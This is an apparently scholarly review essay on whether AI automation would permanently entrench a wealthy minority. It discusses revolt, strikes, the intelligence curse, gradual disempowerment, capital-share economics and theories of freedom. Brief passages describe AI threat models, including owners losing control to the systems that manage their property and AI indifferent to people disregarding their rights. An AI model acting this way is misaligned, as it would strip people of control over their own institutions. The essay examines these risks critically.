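Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson deduce what a group will do from what would benefit the group. If a million people would each gain $10,000 from a successful revolt, and each person who joins raises its chance of success by one in a million, then joining is worth one cent to that person, who may go to prison for it. On this view, a revolt may never begin even if it would greatly benefit the majority.

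Apolte's objection makes surveillance look more effective, because a government only has to frighten individuals, not defeat a crowd. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems and that these purchases do quell unrest. China also exports the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. The findings on unrest concern local protests in an established one-party state, so we can infer little from them about how a mass movement would fare in a democracy.

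### What money could buy without people

Short of revolt, people without wealth can gain influence by being good at something. In an essay on capital after AGI, L Rudolf L argues that AI would take away this route and make money more powerful.

At present it is surprisingly hard to turn money into results, because doing so requires hiring talented people. Investors struggle to recognise talents they lack, and the most gifted people often care more about their own projects than about pay. The Wright brothers had only the resources of a bicycle shop, yet they beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to fly. But once an AI system proves to be a brilliant researcher, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a thousand copies of it, and none of them will leave to pursue projects of their own.

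*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) includes a revised version of the essay and builds on it. Drago and Laine observe that much change comes from people who start without power, since those who have it are content with things as they are. Like Trammell and Patel, they think AI could take over the work of founders, so that an investment fund could turn money directly into hundreds of companies. Thinkers like Keynes and Hayek had influence partly because genius was rare, and large numbers of AI-generated ideologies could drown out future thinkers like them. Drago and Laine expect politics to change least, because most people will want human politicians, and politicians decide what the law allows.

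If Drago and Laine are right, the people who own capital when AI replaces labour keep their advantage permanently. At best, society would resemble a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their position. A worse result would be a permanent aristocracy of AI trillionaires. In their worst case, humanity goes extinct, possibly because the pursuit of money and power had long favoured AI over human prosperity.

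But cheap talent helps outsiders too. If the price of an hour of excellent legal work fell from $1,000 to $1, a tenants' association would gain more than a bank that could always afford good lawyers. Money would become more decisive only if the best systems stayed too expensive for small groups, or if a thousand copies of a system achieved far more than ten. Drago and Laine concede that AI might lower the cost of entering politics, unless expensive systems are meaningfully better than cheap ones.

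### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's main argument is about what happens to public services. They think governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power.

Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, and the adult later pays $300,000 more in taxes because of it. Even a government that cares nothing for children has a reason to spend that money. If machines do all the work, the adult earns no wage to tax, and the government doesn't recover what it spent. Parents may still want human teachers, but it is unclear who would pay them. Drago and Laine call this loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

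Drago and Laine model their argument on the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and suffer more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil can neglect its citizens as long as it can keep exporting the oil. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because oil runs out and producing it still requires some workers.

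Drago and Laine would also take it as a sign that the curse has begun if governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

### How well the oil comparison holds

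Governments with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

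Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the generosity of some oil states to credible threats of revolt. This explanation fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well, and Drago and Laine accept it as an account of the past. But they doubt that threats of revolt will help the majority in future, because a ruler can withdraw concessions later, and AI could detect threats early and use drones to defeat armed uprisings.

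Norway avoided this problem in a different way. Its government invests oil income in a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that relatively democratic states did not. This finding should reassure people in established democracies more than Drago and Laine allow. Drago and Laine reply that few countries resemble Norway and that freedom around the world had declined for nineteen consecutive years.

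Yet Norway has never faced the conditions that full automation would create. Around 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its citizens still teach, nurse, build and fight. Its example shows that a democracy can survive a windfall while it still needs its people's work, which is easier than surviving one when it no longer does.

The wider statistical evidence is disputed. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo countered in 2011 that comparing countries confuses the effects of oil with older differences, since a desert monarchy might have stayed a monarchy without any oil.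 They instead followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic and, if anything, made them less so.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did start to hinder moves to democracy after the 1970s, and that the change is hard to see in the longer record. Ross thinks this happened because governments had by then taken over their oil industries from foreign companies, so the money began to go straight to rulers. If he is right, who owns the income matters as much as where it comes from.

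That weakens the comparison with AI, at least where private companies own the machines. A president who collects oil money directly needs almost nobody's consent, but one who taxes AI companies needs their owners to stay, invest and report their profits. The government would then depend on the wealthy minority instead of millions of workers. The oil analogy is therefore a poor guide to whether AI would free governments from all outside pressure, but it gives some support to the narrower fear that they would listen to whoever funds them.

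### The people a ruler needs

Selectorate theory generalises this fear. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader with $1 billion to spend and a coalition of 1,000 officers can give each of them $1 million. With a coalition of five million voters, the same money is only $200 each, so it would do them more good if spent on hospitals or clean water. On this theory, the fewer supporters leaders need, the more they rely on private favours rather than public services.

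AI could shrink the coalition a ruler depends on by doing the work of police officers, tax collectors and soldiers. But winning a fair election takes the votes of a large part of the population, whether or not those voters have jobs. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that governments in a working democracy will go on serving people even if their labour has no economic value. The danger comes if someone can ignore or rig elections because they no longer need people to carry out their orders.

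Ben Garfinkel's essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) notes that democracies were very rare before industrialisation and have been common for only a few generations. If they spread because industrial economies made ordinary people valuable and hard to suppress, automation could remove the conditions that sustained them. Garfinkel offers this as a tentative long-run forecast. However, ideas, wars and imitation also helped democracy spread, and an institution can outlive its original causes. Drago and Laine likewise grant that culture and institutions are slow to change, though they expect material incentives to outweigh them in the long run.

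Strikes are the most familiar example of people having power because they are needed. If a factory sells $1 million of goods a day and cannot run without its staff, a walkout costs the owner $1 million a day in sales. If machines can keep four-fifths of production going, the cost falls to $200,000 a day, and the owner can wait much longer than the strikers. The remaining workers keep more power if the rest of production depends on their jobs.

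Carvalho adds that the power to strike might pass from workers to the companies that supply AI. Once firms have rebuilt their operations around AI, these suppliers could punish a hostile firm, or even a whole country, by cutting off access. They could also secretly supply a worse version, which the victim might find hard to prove.

Soldiers have a different kind of power, because they can refuse to fire. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a government cannot safely mistreat the families its police and troops come from, since the troops might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Machines have no such family ties. Drago and Laine add that a commander of an AI army needs fewer people to go along with an order, and that software can enforce the chain of command more strictly than custom does. They are unsure whether this makes coups easier,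 since the same controls could restrain someone attempting one.

Drago and Laine also report that in the ancient world, bronze was so scarce that only a small class of chariot-riding warriors could afford good weapons, and that class dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. Whether AI resembles bronze or iron depends on how cheaply people outside government can obtain effective weapons and defences.

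### How one loss can lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the majority loses its economic power, it may be unable to use the state to win it back. In their view, the economy, culture and the state all respond to people partly for the same reason: they need people to function.

People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, boycotting products or going on strike. But Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on people does more to keep them serving people's interests, and that its importance is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output and wages about 60%, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. If AI took over the work, money would no longer go to workers by default, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

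Influence over the economy can then be used to gain influence over law and culture. An industry that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win laws that raise its profits further. Similar pressure on culture could leave the public less willing to object.

Taxing AI profits to pay every citizen an income is the obvious remedy, but it carries a risk. People who used to fund the state would depend on it, which would shift power from citizens to the state. Acemoglu and Robinson's problem of broken promises applies here too, because the payments would be secure only if recipients could resist losing them.

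None of this requires a conspiracy or a sudden leap in AI. Firms and governments adopt AI to keep up with their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people might stay prosperous throughout, with rising output hiding their loss of influence.

They are concerned with humanity as a whole, and in their scenario the owners may eventually lose control to the systems that manage their property. A minority that entrenched itself by removing human workers, officers and managers might therefore not keep its position for long. They do not measure how strongly the loss of influence in one system weakens the others. They also say that the links between systems are neutral, so a strong labour movement or an angry electorate could use them in the other direction.

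### The Oxford scenario

Carvalho, of the University of Oxford, combines many of these mechanisms into one sequence. He calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

The sequence starts when governments that are anxious about China and need growth to pay for pensions and healthcare exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and intellectual property. The governments also finance these companies, limit competition among them and protect them as military assets. The companies then expand through the economy by buying suppliers and taking over customers' profits. For example, an accounting firm that has dismissed most of its staff and rebuilt its work around one AI system can hardly refuse a price increase.

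Mass unemployment would cut income-tax revenue just as more people needed support. The government would have to turn to the AI companies for money, and Carvalho expects them to demand a say in how it spends that money.

Wealthy families might then stop depending on the market. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays workers and buys food, and the state taxes it at several points. Carvalho imagines the family converting the factory to make robots that cook, clean and farm the family's own land. No sale would take place, so the state would have no sales or income to tax. Unlike a feudal lord, who always needed his steward, blacksmith and peasants, these families could do without such workers. Carvalho fears that as they lost daily contact with everyone else, they would also lose sympathy for them.

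He adds that AI could discourage people from learning skills, which would speed all this up. In 2023 an AI system for programming contests went from average performance to beating 85% of participants. A student who reads that news may decide not to learn programming. If enough students do the same, an unchanged system might beat 95% of the next generation. People's skills could also decline because they have fewer colleagues and role models to learn from. AI would then overtake people sooner, partly because people had become less skilled. In this scenario total output might shrink, whereas Trammell and Patel expect rapid growth.

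Carvalho thought cheap AI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable and inexpensive model in January 2025. If anyone can build advanced AI, the leading companies lose much of their power over customers and governments. But even without a monopoly, the wealthy could stop depending on workers, and skills could decline.

The self-sufficient family is the weakest part of the argument. A household that makes everything itself gives up the benefits of specialisation, and one car factory cannot also produce advanced chips and medicines. Carvalho suggests in a footnote that wealthy families might trade among themselves, but a government can tax those transactions. Even if a family sold nothing, the government could levy a wealth tax on its factory and land, unless the state had already become too weak to collect it.

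### How much automation each argument needs

These arguments depend on different amounts of automation. A check on the minority's power can weaken when AI replaces a few people but not disappear until AI can replace nearly everyone.

| Check on the minority | It weakens when AI can | It disappears only when AI can |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | identify organisers and track crowds | defeat an uprising without human help |
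| Strikes | cover for some of the strikers | do every job that production depends on |
| The state's need for taxpayers | earn a growing part of taxable income | earn nearly all of it |
| Refusal by soldiers and officials | replace some of them | replace nearly all of them reliably |

The intelligence curse in its full form, Garfinkel's worry about democracy and Carvalho's self-sufficient families all depend on full or nearly full automation. L Rudolf L's claim about blocked mobility requires AI that outperforms the most talented people, and partial automation may even increase mobility. Drago and Laine acknowledge that current tools make it easier to start a company with a small team.

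A weaker labour market is enough to reduce unions' power and start the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The loss of skills that Carvalho describes could also begin early, since it depends on what students expect. Surveillance does not depend on any change in the labour market.

The order in which automation arrives could therefore matter a great deal. If a country had automated factories but a human army, a government that let its people go hungry would depend on soldiers whose own parents were hungry. If it had an automated army but human workers, the government could break up protests but could not force people to work well. The majority would lose both protections only after machines had replaced both soldiers and workers, and until then it could use whichever protection remained to defend its votes.

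## Why others expect the imbalance to stay limited, reversible or harmless

The political case for entrenchment depends heavily on how far labour's share of national income would fall, because people who still earn a good part of that income can strike, pay taxes and save. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share from around 30% to 60 or 70%. He doubts that it would reach 100%, as Trammell and Patel expect, because that requires much stronger assumptions.

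### Where the capital share might stop

Albrecht, an economist, sees two ways labour's share could fall to zero. One is for machines to replace workers perfectly, so that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is infinite and people have no advantage in any task. He thinks labour would then be worthless, which slightly overstates the result. In Korinek and Stiglitz's version of this case, people still earn what it costs to hire an equivalent machine, though their share of a growing economy shrinks towards zero.

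The other way needs only a σ above 1, but capital must then grow without end relative to labour. People will keep adding machines only while the returns cover the costs. Each year, the owner of a $100,000 robot puts off spending that money, and the robot loses value through wear and the arrival of newer models. Albrecht puts the reward people need for waiting at 3 to 5% a year and suggests 5% for wear. For the most advanced AI hardware, obsolescence could add another 20 to 30%. In his illustration the costs total 33%, so each new robot must earn $33,000 a year, however many already exist.

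The production function introduced earlier shows what happens if the return falls short. When σ is 2, the return on capital multiplied by the capital share stays constant as capital accumulates. Let h be the return that owners require and m the level towards which the actual return falls. If m is below h, people stop adding capital once the return has dropped to h, and the capital share settles at

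θ = m / h

With h at 33%, the results are:

| Level towards which the return falls (m) | Final capital share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 15% | 45% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 30% | 91% |
| 33% or more | 100% |

Albrecht's middle case, a capital share of 50 to 70%, corresponds to an m of roughly 17 to 23%. He calls the outcome in which labour earns nothing a "knife-edge". That description fits perfect substitution, but any m above h produces the same outcome. Obsolescence of 25% a year requires machines to keep improving very quickly. Once progress slowed, h, the required return, might drop to about 8%, which is below every m in the table, and capital would start growing again. So obsolescence may only postpone what Trammell and Patel predict. A lasting shortage of land or energy would be a firmer barrier, because the return could then keep falling.

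Albrecht also asks what people mean by "robots building robots". It could mean that machines need fewer workers, that they need fewer scarce materials, that they cost less to build, or that owners can move them wherever returns are highest. Each would lead people to build more capital. But unlimited growth requires these effects to be strong enough to keep returns up for ever, and the phrase doesn't specify how strong they are. Returns also depend on the value of the output rather than its volume. A factory may make its trillionth chip as easily as its first, but buyers may pay much less for it.

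Even the middle case would be a large change. Suppose the wealthiest tenth owns all capital and everyone earns the same wage. If capital's share of income is 30%, that tenth receives 37% of income and the income Gini is 0.27. If capital's share is 60%, the tenth receives 64% and the Gini doubles to 0.54. The other 90% would still receive 36% of income and could still threaten to strike, which they could not do if capital's share reached 100%.

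Trammell and Patel's growth gap also required the wealthy minority to save more or earn higher returns than everyone else. Albrecht mentions returns only in passing, but AI might make them more equal. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a future in which everyone has an equally good AI adviser and earns the same return. If people also saved at the same rate, the wealthy minority's share would stop growing.

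Equal advice would not make people save equally, though. In Alexander's example, someone who invests half of a $50,000 basic income at a thousandfold return has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has nothing extra. He also considers large families, which used to break up fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. But at a 5% return, a fortune that nobody spends grows more than fourfold in thirty years, so each heir could be as rich as the founder. Alexander doubts that large families would change much, since some tycoons would keep their fortunes whole.

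### Whether the first owners keep their lead

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, expect competition to wear down early advantages. They compare current forecasts with those of Karl Marx, who correctly saw pressures on wages and a tendency for capital to accumulate, and predicted a crisis. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and Goldstein and Salib judge that inequality is lower and political power more widely spread. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

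They argue that owning a resource doesn't give anyone a monopoly on ideas for using it. If the owner holds out for a better price, other people have a reason to invent a substitute, and the owner may end up with something nobody wants. Trade also moves resources to those who can make the most of them, whoever owned them first. When a firm still has too much market power, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

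This is good evidence about firms but weaker evidence about fortunes. An owner who sells a mine to a more capable operator still has the money from the sale. An heir to an oil fortune who sells in time and buys a small share of every company in the world could lose little if solar power then ruined the oil industry. Breaking up a company doesn't take its shareholders' wealth either, since they usually receive shares in the new companies. Firms can therefore compete while the same class of people continues to own them, unless new founders keep displacing old investors, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to take over the founders' work.

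The comparison with oil and steel also assumes that AI is not a natural monopoly, an industry, such as water supply, in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. AI has some of the same features, because training a system is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. If training costs $10 billion a year and each customer adds $100, a single firm with 100 million customers has costs of $200 per customer. If two firms split those customers equally and each trains its own system, they have costs of $300 per customer.

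With a billion customers, the figures are $110 and $120, and many buyers would pay the extra $10 to have a choice of supplier. In this example, a larger market can support rivals. But if the leading firms respond by spending ten times as much on training, costs return to $200 and $300, and the smaller rival again struggles to compete. The case for competition depends on training costs growing more slowly than the market, or on latecomers being able to copy the leaders cheaply.

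### What both sides take for granted

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that unlimited inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions as basic mathematics. But he says many of those assumptions are unstated, and he finds them implausible. For their conclusion to hold, people must survive, stay in control of AI, continue to own most capital, and invest sensibly in a world they no longer understand. Governments must also respect property on any scale, up to the ownership of whole galaxies.

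He is particularly struck that the owners are all human. If the law let AI systems own property, the wealth of those built to earn the highest returns would eventually exceed every human fortune. If the law didn't allow this, he thinks it would be hard for AI systems to trade or do business. Either way, the gap between the wealthy minority and everyone else may matter less than the gap between humans and AI systems.

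Mowshowitz is equally critical of the economists who replied to Trammell and Patel. Many of them rely on comparative advantage, the principle that people who are worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing what they are least bad at. This principle implies that people will have some work, but not that they can live on the wage. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents, no employer needs to pay that person more than ten cents an hour. He also rejects the idea that open markets would provide for everyone by lowering prices, because a person without wages or capital could not buy even very cheap food.

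These criticisms show how many assumptions must hold at once for the long-run forecast to be meaningful, but they don't establish that inequality would stay small. The claim about the wealthy minority already assumes that machines will be obedient, so someone who accepts it can set aside the worry about AIs becoming owners themselves. The doubt about property remains, because it applies even if the machines obey.

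### Claims that a state can cancel

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti takes this doubt furthest. He pictures a future economy as a pyramid. Machines at the bottom do all the work, and the state at the top enforces the law. Between them is a thin layer of shareholders, who do not work, fight or govern. They own a legal claim to part of the profits, which is worth something only while the state enforces it.

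Suppose a war breaks out and the government wants the shareholders' factories. The owners sue, but they have no army and nobody needs their work, so the government arrests them and takes their shares by changing a few entries in a database. A board of generals and members of Congress replaces the old one, and the AI systems go on making missiles. Governments today have a reason not to do this, because people who fear confiscation stop investing and working hard, but obedient machines would work just as well for a new owner.

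Borretti acknowledges that his argument depends on whether the wealthy minority already controls the state. If it does, it will not let the state expropriate its wealth, but he thinks the wealthy don't have that much political power. Carvalho and the other writers who fear dependence on AI companies would disagree. A government that gets most of its revenue from ten firms may find their owners hard to arrest, at least until it can run the firms without them.

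Expropriation would also be a poor kind of reversal, because it would take wealth from the minority without giving it to the majority, unless the majority controlled the state. In Borretti's story, the officials closest to the weapons take over, but they lose power too. People need sleep and take time to decide, so a country that lets AI run its defence gains an advantage over one that waits for human decisions. Borretti expects this kind of competition to turn human rulers into figureheads.

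The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the AI's motives. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to respect their property, and one that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. A commenter on the post points out a more likely possibility, which is that companies may build systems that follow written instructions in the spirit the company intended, much as they do today. Such systems would leave decisions about property to whoever writes the instructions, rather than ignoring property law or redistributing everything on moral grounds.

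Some critics of the idea of a permanent underclass have drawn on Roman history, in which an entrenched elite eventually lost power. Over several centuries, great landowners used slave labour to undercut free farmers, many of whom fell into debt or became tenants. From the late third century, emperors tied people to their occupations to keep the land worked and the taxes paid. A law of 332 allowed landlords to chain tenants suspected of planning to flee. The senatorial class gained much from these changes but still lost its dominance in the western empire. By the eighth century, military aristocracies and the Church held most of the power there, though some old families survived by joining them.

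Those who supplied the force had displaced those who supplied the money. The suggested parallel to the suppliers of force is AI, or whoever commands it. But many peasants remained tied to the land under their new lords. An elite can fall while the imbalance it created survives, so the fall of past elites does not in itself show that the majority recovered. Industrial workers did much better, winning the vote and the welfare state within a few generations. However, their employers needed them, and full automation would change that.

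### Redistribution while votes still count

Despite their forecast, Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution would become easier under full automation, provided democracy lasts. Today a very high tax on a surgeon's earnings may lead the surgeon to work fewer hours and perform fewer operations. A robot surgeon would work the same hours whatever the tax rate. Mowshowitz objects that people would still decide how to use the robots, and that a tax could change those decisions. High taxes may also discourage people from building more robots. Both effects are reasons to design a tax carefully, but neither brings back the problem of people working less.

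Voters' attitudes could change as well. Alexander thinks people tolerate great fortunes partly because they regard capitalism as necessary for growth. They might be less tolerant, he suggests, of plutocrats who were immortal and did no work. He thinks governments would quite likely step in. If output per person rose a hundredfold, from $80,000 to $8 million, they could give everyone an income of $80,000 with a tax of just 1% of output.

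All of this depends on the majority still controlling the state. Mowshowitz expects heavy redistribution if it does, but he doubts that voters would keep real power once they no longer mattered to the economy or the army. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader gives the example that a government could halve the payments of people whose opinions it dislikes, and they would have no labour to withhold in response.

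Alexander's essay suggests a practical test of who would be in charge, which is to check any instructions an AI system has for disagreements between its maker and its government. The owners of a few companies could become more powerful than parliament if AI systems must obey their makers. If the systems must obey the government instead, elections may still decide who rules, but a president who wanted to end elections would have the same obedient machines. Alexander thinks the world would be safer if many companies and institutions ran their own AI, so that no alliance among them could overthrow the government.

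### Power from the capacity to disrupt

Trammell and Patel add that people can have power without being needed, because a group that contributes nothing to production may still be able to interrupt it. Unemployed people have no labour to withdraw, but if they block the roads into a port, its owners must deal with them.

Such power could even grow as wealth concentrates, because owners with more to lose have more reason to pay to prevent unrest. If an economy produces 1,000, of which the wealthy minority receives 950 and the majority 50, unrest that stops a tenth of production would cost the minority 95 and the majority 5. The minority would be better off paying anything up to 95 to prevent it, and a payment of 95 would nearly triple the majority's income. If the minority had received only 400, the same unrest would have cost it 40.

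So a majority without valuable work need not be helpless. But surveillance would weaken this power, as it weakens the threat of revolt, because owners who can prevent unrest cheaply have little reason to pay for peace.

The capacity to disrupt would also be a bad foundation for everyday politics. Elections give each person one vote, whereas disruption gives more power to the people most willing and able to do harm, so fifty saboteurs may obtain more than five million peaceful citizens. People must occasionally carry out a threat for others to believe it, and the harm may fall on patients in a hospital without power rather than on the owners of the power station. Each episode also gives the government an argument for more surveillance, which weakens the majority's next threat. And a concession made under pressure may last only as long as the pressure does, which Acemoglu and Robinson thought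 was why poor people wanted the vote.

Disruption makes more sense as a backstop for elections. A president who considers cancelling an election must think about what millions of angry people could do, even if none of them has a job. The threat of disruption can therefore help protect the vote without being carried out, while people routinely decide taxes by voting. This arrangement is tolerable as long as voting gets results, but if elections stopped changing anything, people would have only the threat left.

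### A future in which everyone is rich

A different response is that the imbalance would not matter. If the poorest person alive lived better than a millionaire does now, perhaps nobody should mind who owned the rest.

This idea appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it the least bad plan it knows of. The American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, so superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). AI systems take over most office jobs in the 2030s, and voters respond with a payment to every citizen. Governments tie the payment to the amount of computing power the economy produces. It starts at $25,000 a year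 in 2033 and rises 64-fold to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

Alexander supports the plan because he argues that powerful AI would create "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". An epilogue and a supplement on the government of space cover the final stage, including how people might divide up the galaxies. He says the team kept this material out of the main text because they feared that talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

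In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, as critics describe it, people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them. Those who were already wealthy can buy these claims with property on Earth, so they permanently hold far more of the universe than everyone else. The others remain very rich by 2026 standards and have certain universal rights. *AI 2040* leaves some details of those rights, such as the exact boundaries of torture and slavery, for advanced AI to help work out. It regards large-scale redistribution as politically out of reach, and the lasting inequality as worth accepting for a future that is otherwise wonderful and far better than extinction or rule by a few.

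Critics replied in July 2026 that this kind of inequality would affect more than luxuries. Another house adds little once people have all the houses they want, but if people can extend their lives or run their minds on computers, more energy would let them live longer. Someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The poorer person would have an unimaginably long life but would still die much sooner, because of how people happened to divide wealth in a single decade.

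The critics also point out that poor people in rich countries rarely starve, but some still die because they cannot afford medicine or housing. Growth removed the old dangers but left others that money could have prevented, and the critics expect something similar to happen again in a milder form. They add that if people believe their holdings on a particular day will fix their position permanently, they will take reckless risks to get more before then and resist safety measures that might delay their reward.

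Finally, the critics object to letting people sell their shares of the galaxies. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. An equal division of the galaxies could also end with a few people in control. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also block trades that benefit both sides.

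The promise of a comfortable galaxy also depends on someone protecting that galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) observes that distance makes ordinary law enforcement very hard in space. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, the galaxy's neighbours might not find out for millions of years. People with a legal right to great wealth would therefore need local protection, and they would depend on whoever provided it.

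### Having enough and being at someone's mercy

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic defence of the view that such inequality could be harmless. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), he argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, and that some having more than others does not matter in itself. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, with only forty units available. If they share equally, each gets four units and they all die. If eight of them get five units each, those eight live. Equality has no value in this case. Frankfurt thought that people who object to inequality are often really troubled that some have too little.

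Mowshowitz takes a similar position. If offered a life a thousand times richer than his present one, without ageing or death, he would accept at once and let other people own the galaxies. He reads Patel as objecting to heirs who own galaxies even if everyone else had $10 million a year. On Frankfurt's view, Patel would need to name something the person with $10 million a year still lacks. The critics of *AI 2040* have an answer, years of life, but a defender of Frankfurt could reply that a million years is enough.

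Mowshowitz adds the condition, however, that the political order must be stable, so that people can enjoy their money in peace. He grants that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into power. Frankfurt's view is compatible with this concern, since inequality can have bad effects even if it isn't bad in itself.

Philip Pettit thinks the power would be wrong even if nobody ever abused it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another when they can interfere in the other's choices as they please, without having to answer for it. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may live comfortably and never receive a harsh order, but he does as he likes only because the master allows it. Unlike a free person, he has a reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. Only a change in the master's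 powers would solve the problem, however kind he is.

Suppose two people each receive $1.6 million a year. The first is paid under a law that she and her fellow citizens can defend in court and at elections. The second is paid by the founder of an AI company, who has never stopped the payments but could at any time. On Frankfurt's view both have enough, at least while the payments continue, but on Pettit's view the second person is not free. Borretti similarly suggests that people living under benevolent machines might be in a cage "so big you can't see the bars".

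A well-known objection to Pettit's idea is that any large group of citizens could gang up on any individual, so everyone seems to be at somebody's mercy in every society, however equal. Thomas Simpson made this objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Defenders of Pettit answer that a crowd that might form one day does not yet dominate anyone, whereas the founder can act immediately. The answer works best if domination comes in degrees, so that people are freer when someone who wanted to harm them would first have to persuade many others. By that measure, a person subject to the founder is in a much worse position than one who faces only a possible crowd, though neither is perfectly safe.

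Even someone who cares only about people's welfare, and finds Pettit's idea of freedom too abstract, has a reason to worry. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the founder, or whoever inherits the company, permanently ends the payments. The payments then have about a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a hundred, and a less than 1% chance of lasting five hundred. The longer people expect to live, the less they can rely on anyone's goodwill, and the more it matters whether they could restore the payments themselves.

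## Whether AI is replacing labour and concentrating wealth

Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, rising above 1. If σ stays below 1, labour keeps much of its value, and the political arguments that the imbalance would become entrenched are much weaker.

### What sixty years of estimates can show

*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) collects 2,419 estimates of σ from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The estimates vary widely, and the paper attributes most of the variation to how each study treats technical progress.

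An example shows why this matters. Suppose wages rise by 2% a year relative to the cost of capital, while inventions make each worker 2% more effective every year. In the standard model, capital per worker then grows each year by

σ × 2% + (1 − σ) × 2% = 2%

whatever σ is. An economist who overlooks the inventions sees wages and capital per worker rising in step, and concludes that σ is 1 even if it is really 0.5. Knoblach and colleagues nevertheless reject a σ of exactly 1, and careful long-run estimates for the United States tend to lie around 0.6 or 0.7.

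Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, avoided the problem by starting with data from individual factories. When wages rise, a factory can replace some workers with machines, and customers can switch to factories that already employ few people. Combining both responses, they estimated σ for American manufacturing at 0.5 to 0.7, slightly lower than in 1970. Computers and industrial robots therefore didn't make capital a better substitute for labour over that period, at least in manufacturing.

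A fall in labour's share of income is poor evidence that σ has passed 1. If σ is below 1, cheaper machines should raise that share, but it can still fall for other reasons. For example, new technology can take over particular tasks while the economy as a whole still needs workers. In a 2014 draft, Oberfield and Raval concluded that changes in the prices of capital and labour could not by themselves explain why the share had fallen.

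In 2014, the economist Matthew Rognlie challenged Piketty's contrary evidence from Britain and France. According to Trammell and Patel, he argued that capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions there, once one leaves out housing and allows for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods. A house provides shelter with almost no labour, so a housing boom can raise capital's share of income without machines replacing workers.

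Depreciation matters because owners who want to keep their capital intact must use part of its earnings to replace worn-out machines. Suppose capital earns 40 out of an output of 100, and 20 of that goes on replacements. The owners are left with 20 out of 80, so their share is 25% rather than 40%. σ shrinks in the same proportion, so a σ of 1.2 before depreciation becomes 1.2 × 25/40 = 0.75 after it. The correction could be large for AI. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, lose 30% of their value a year.

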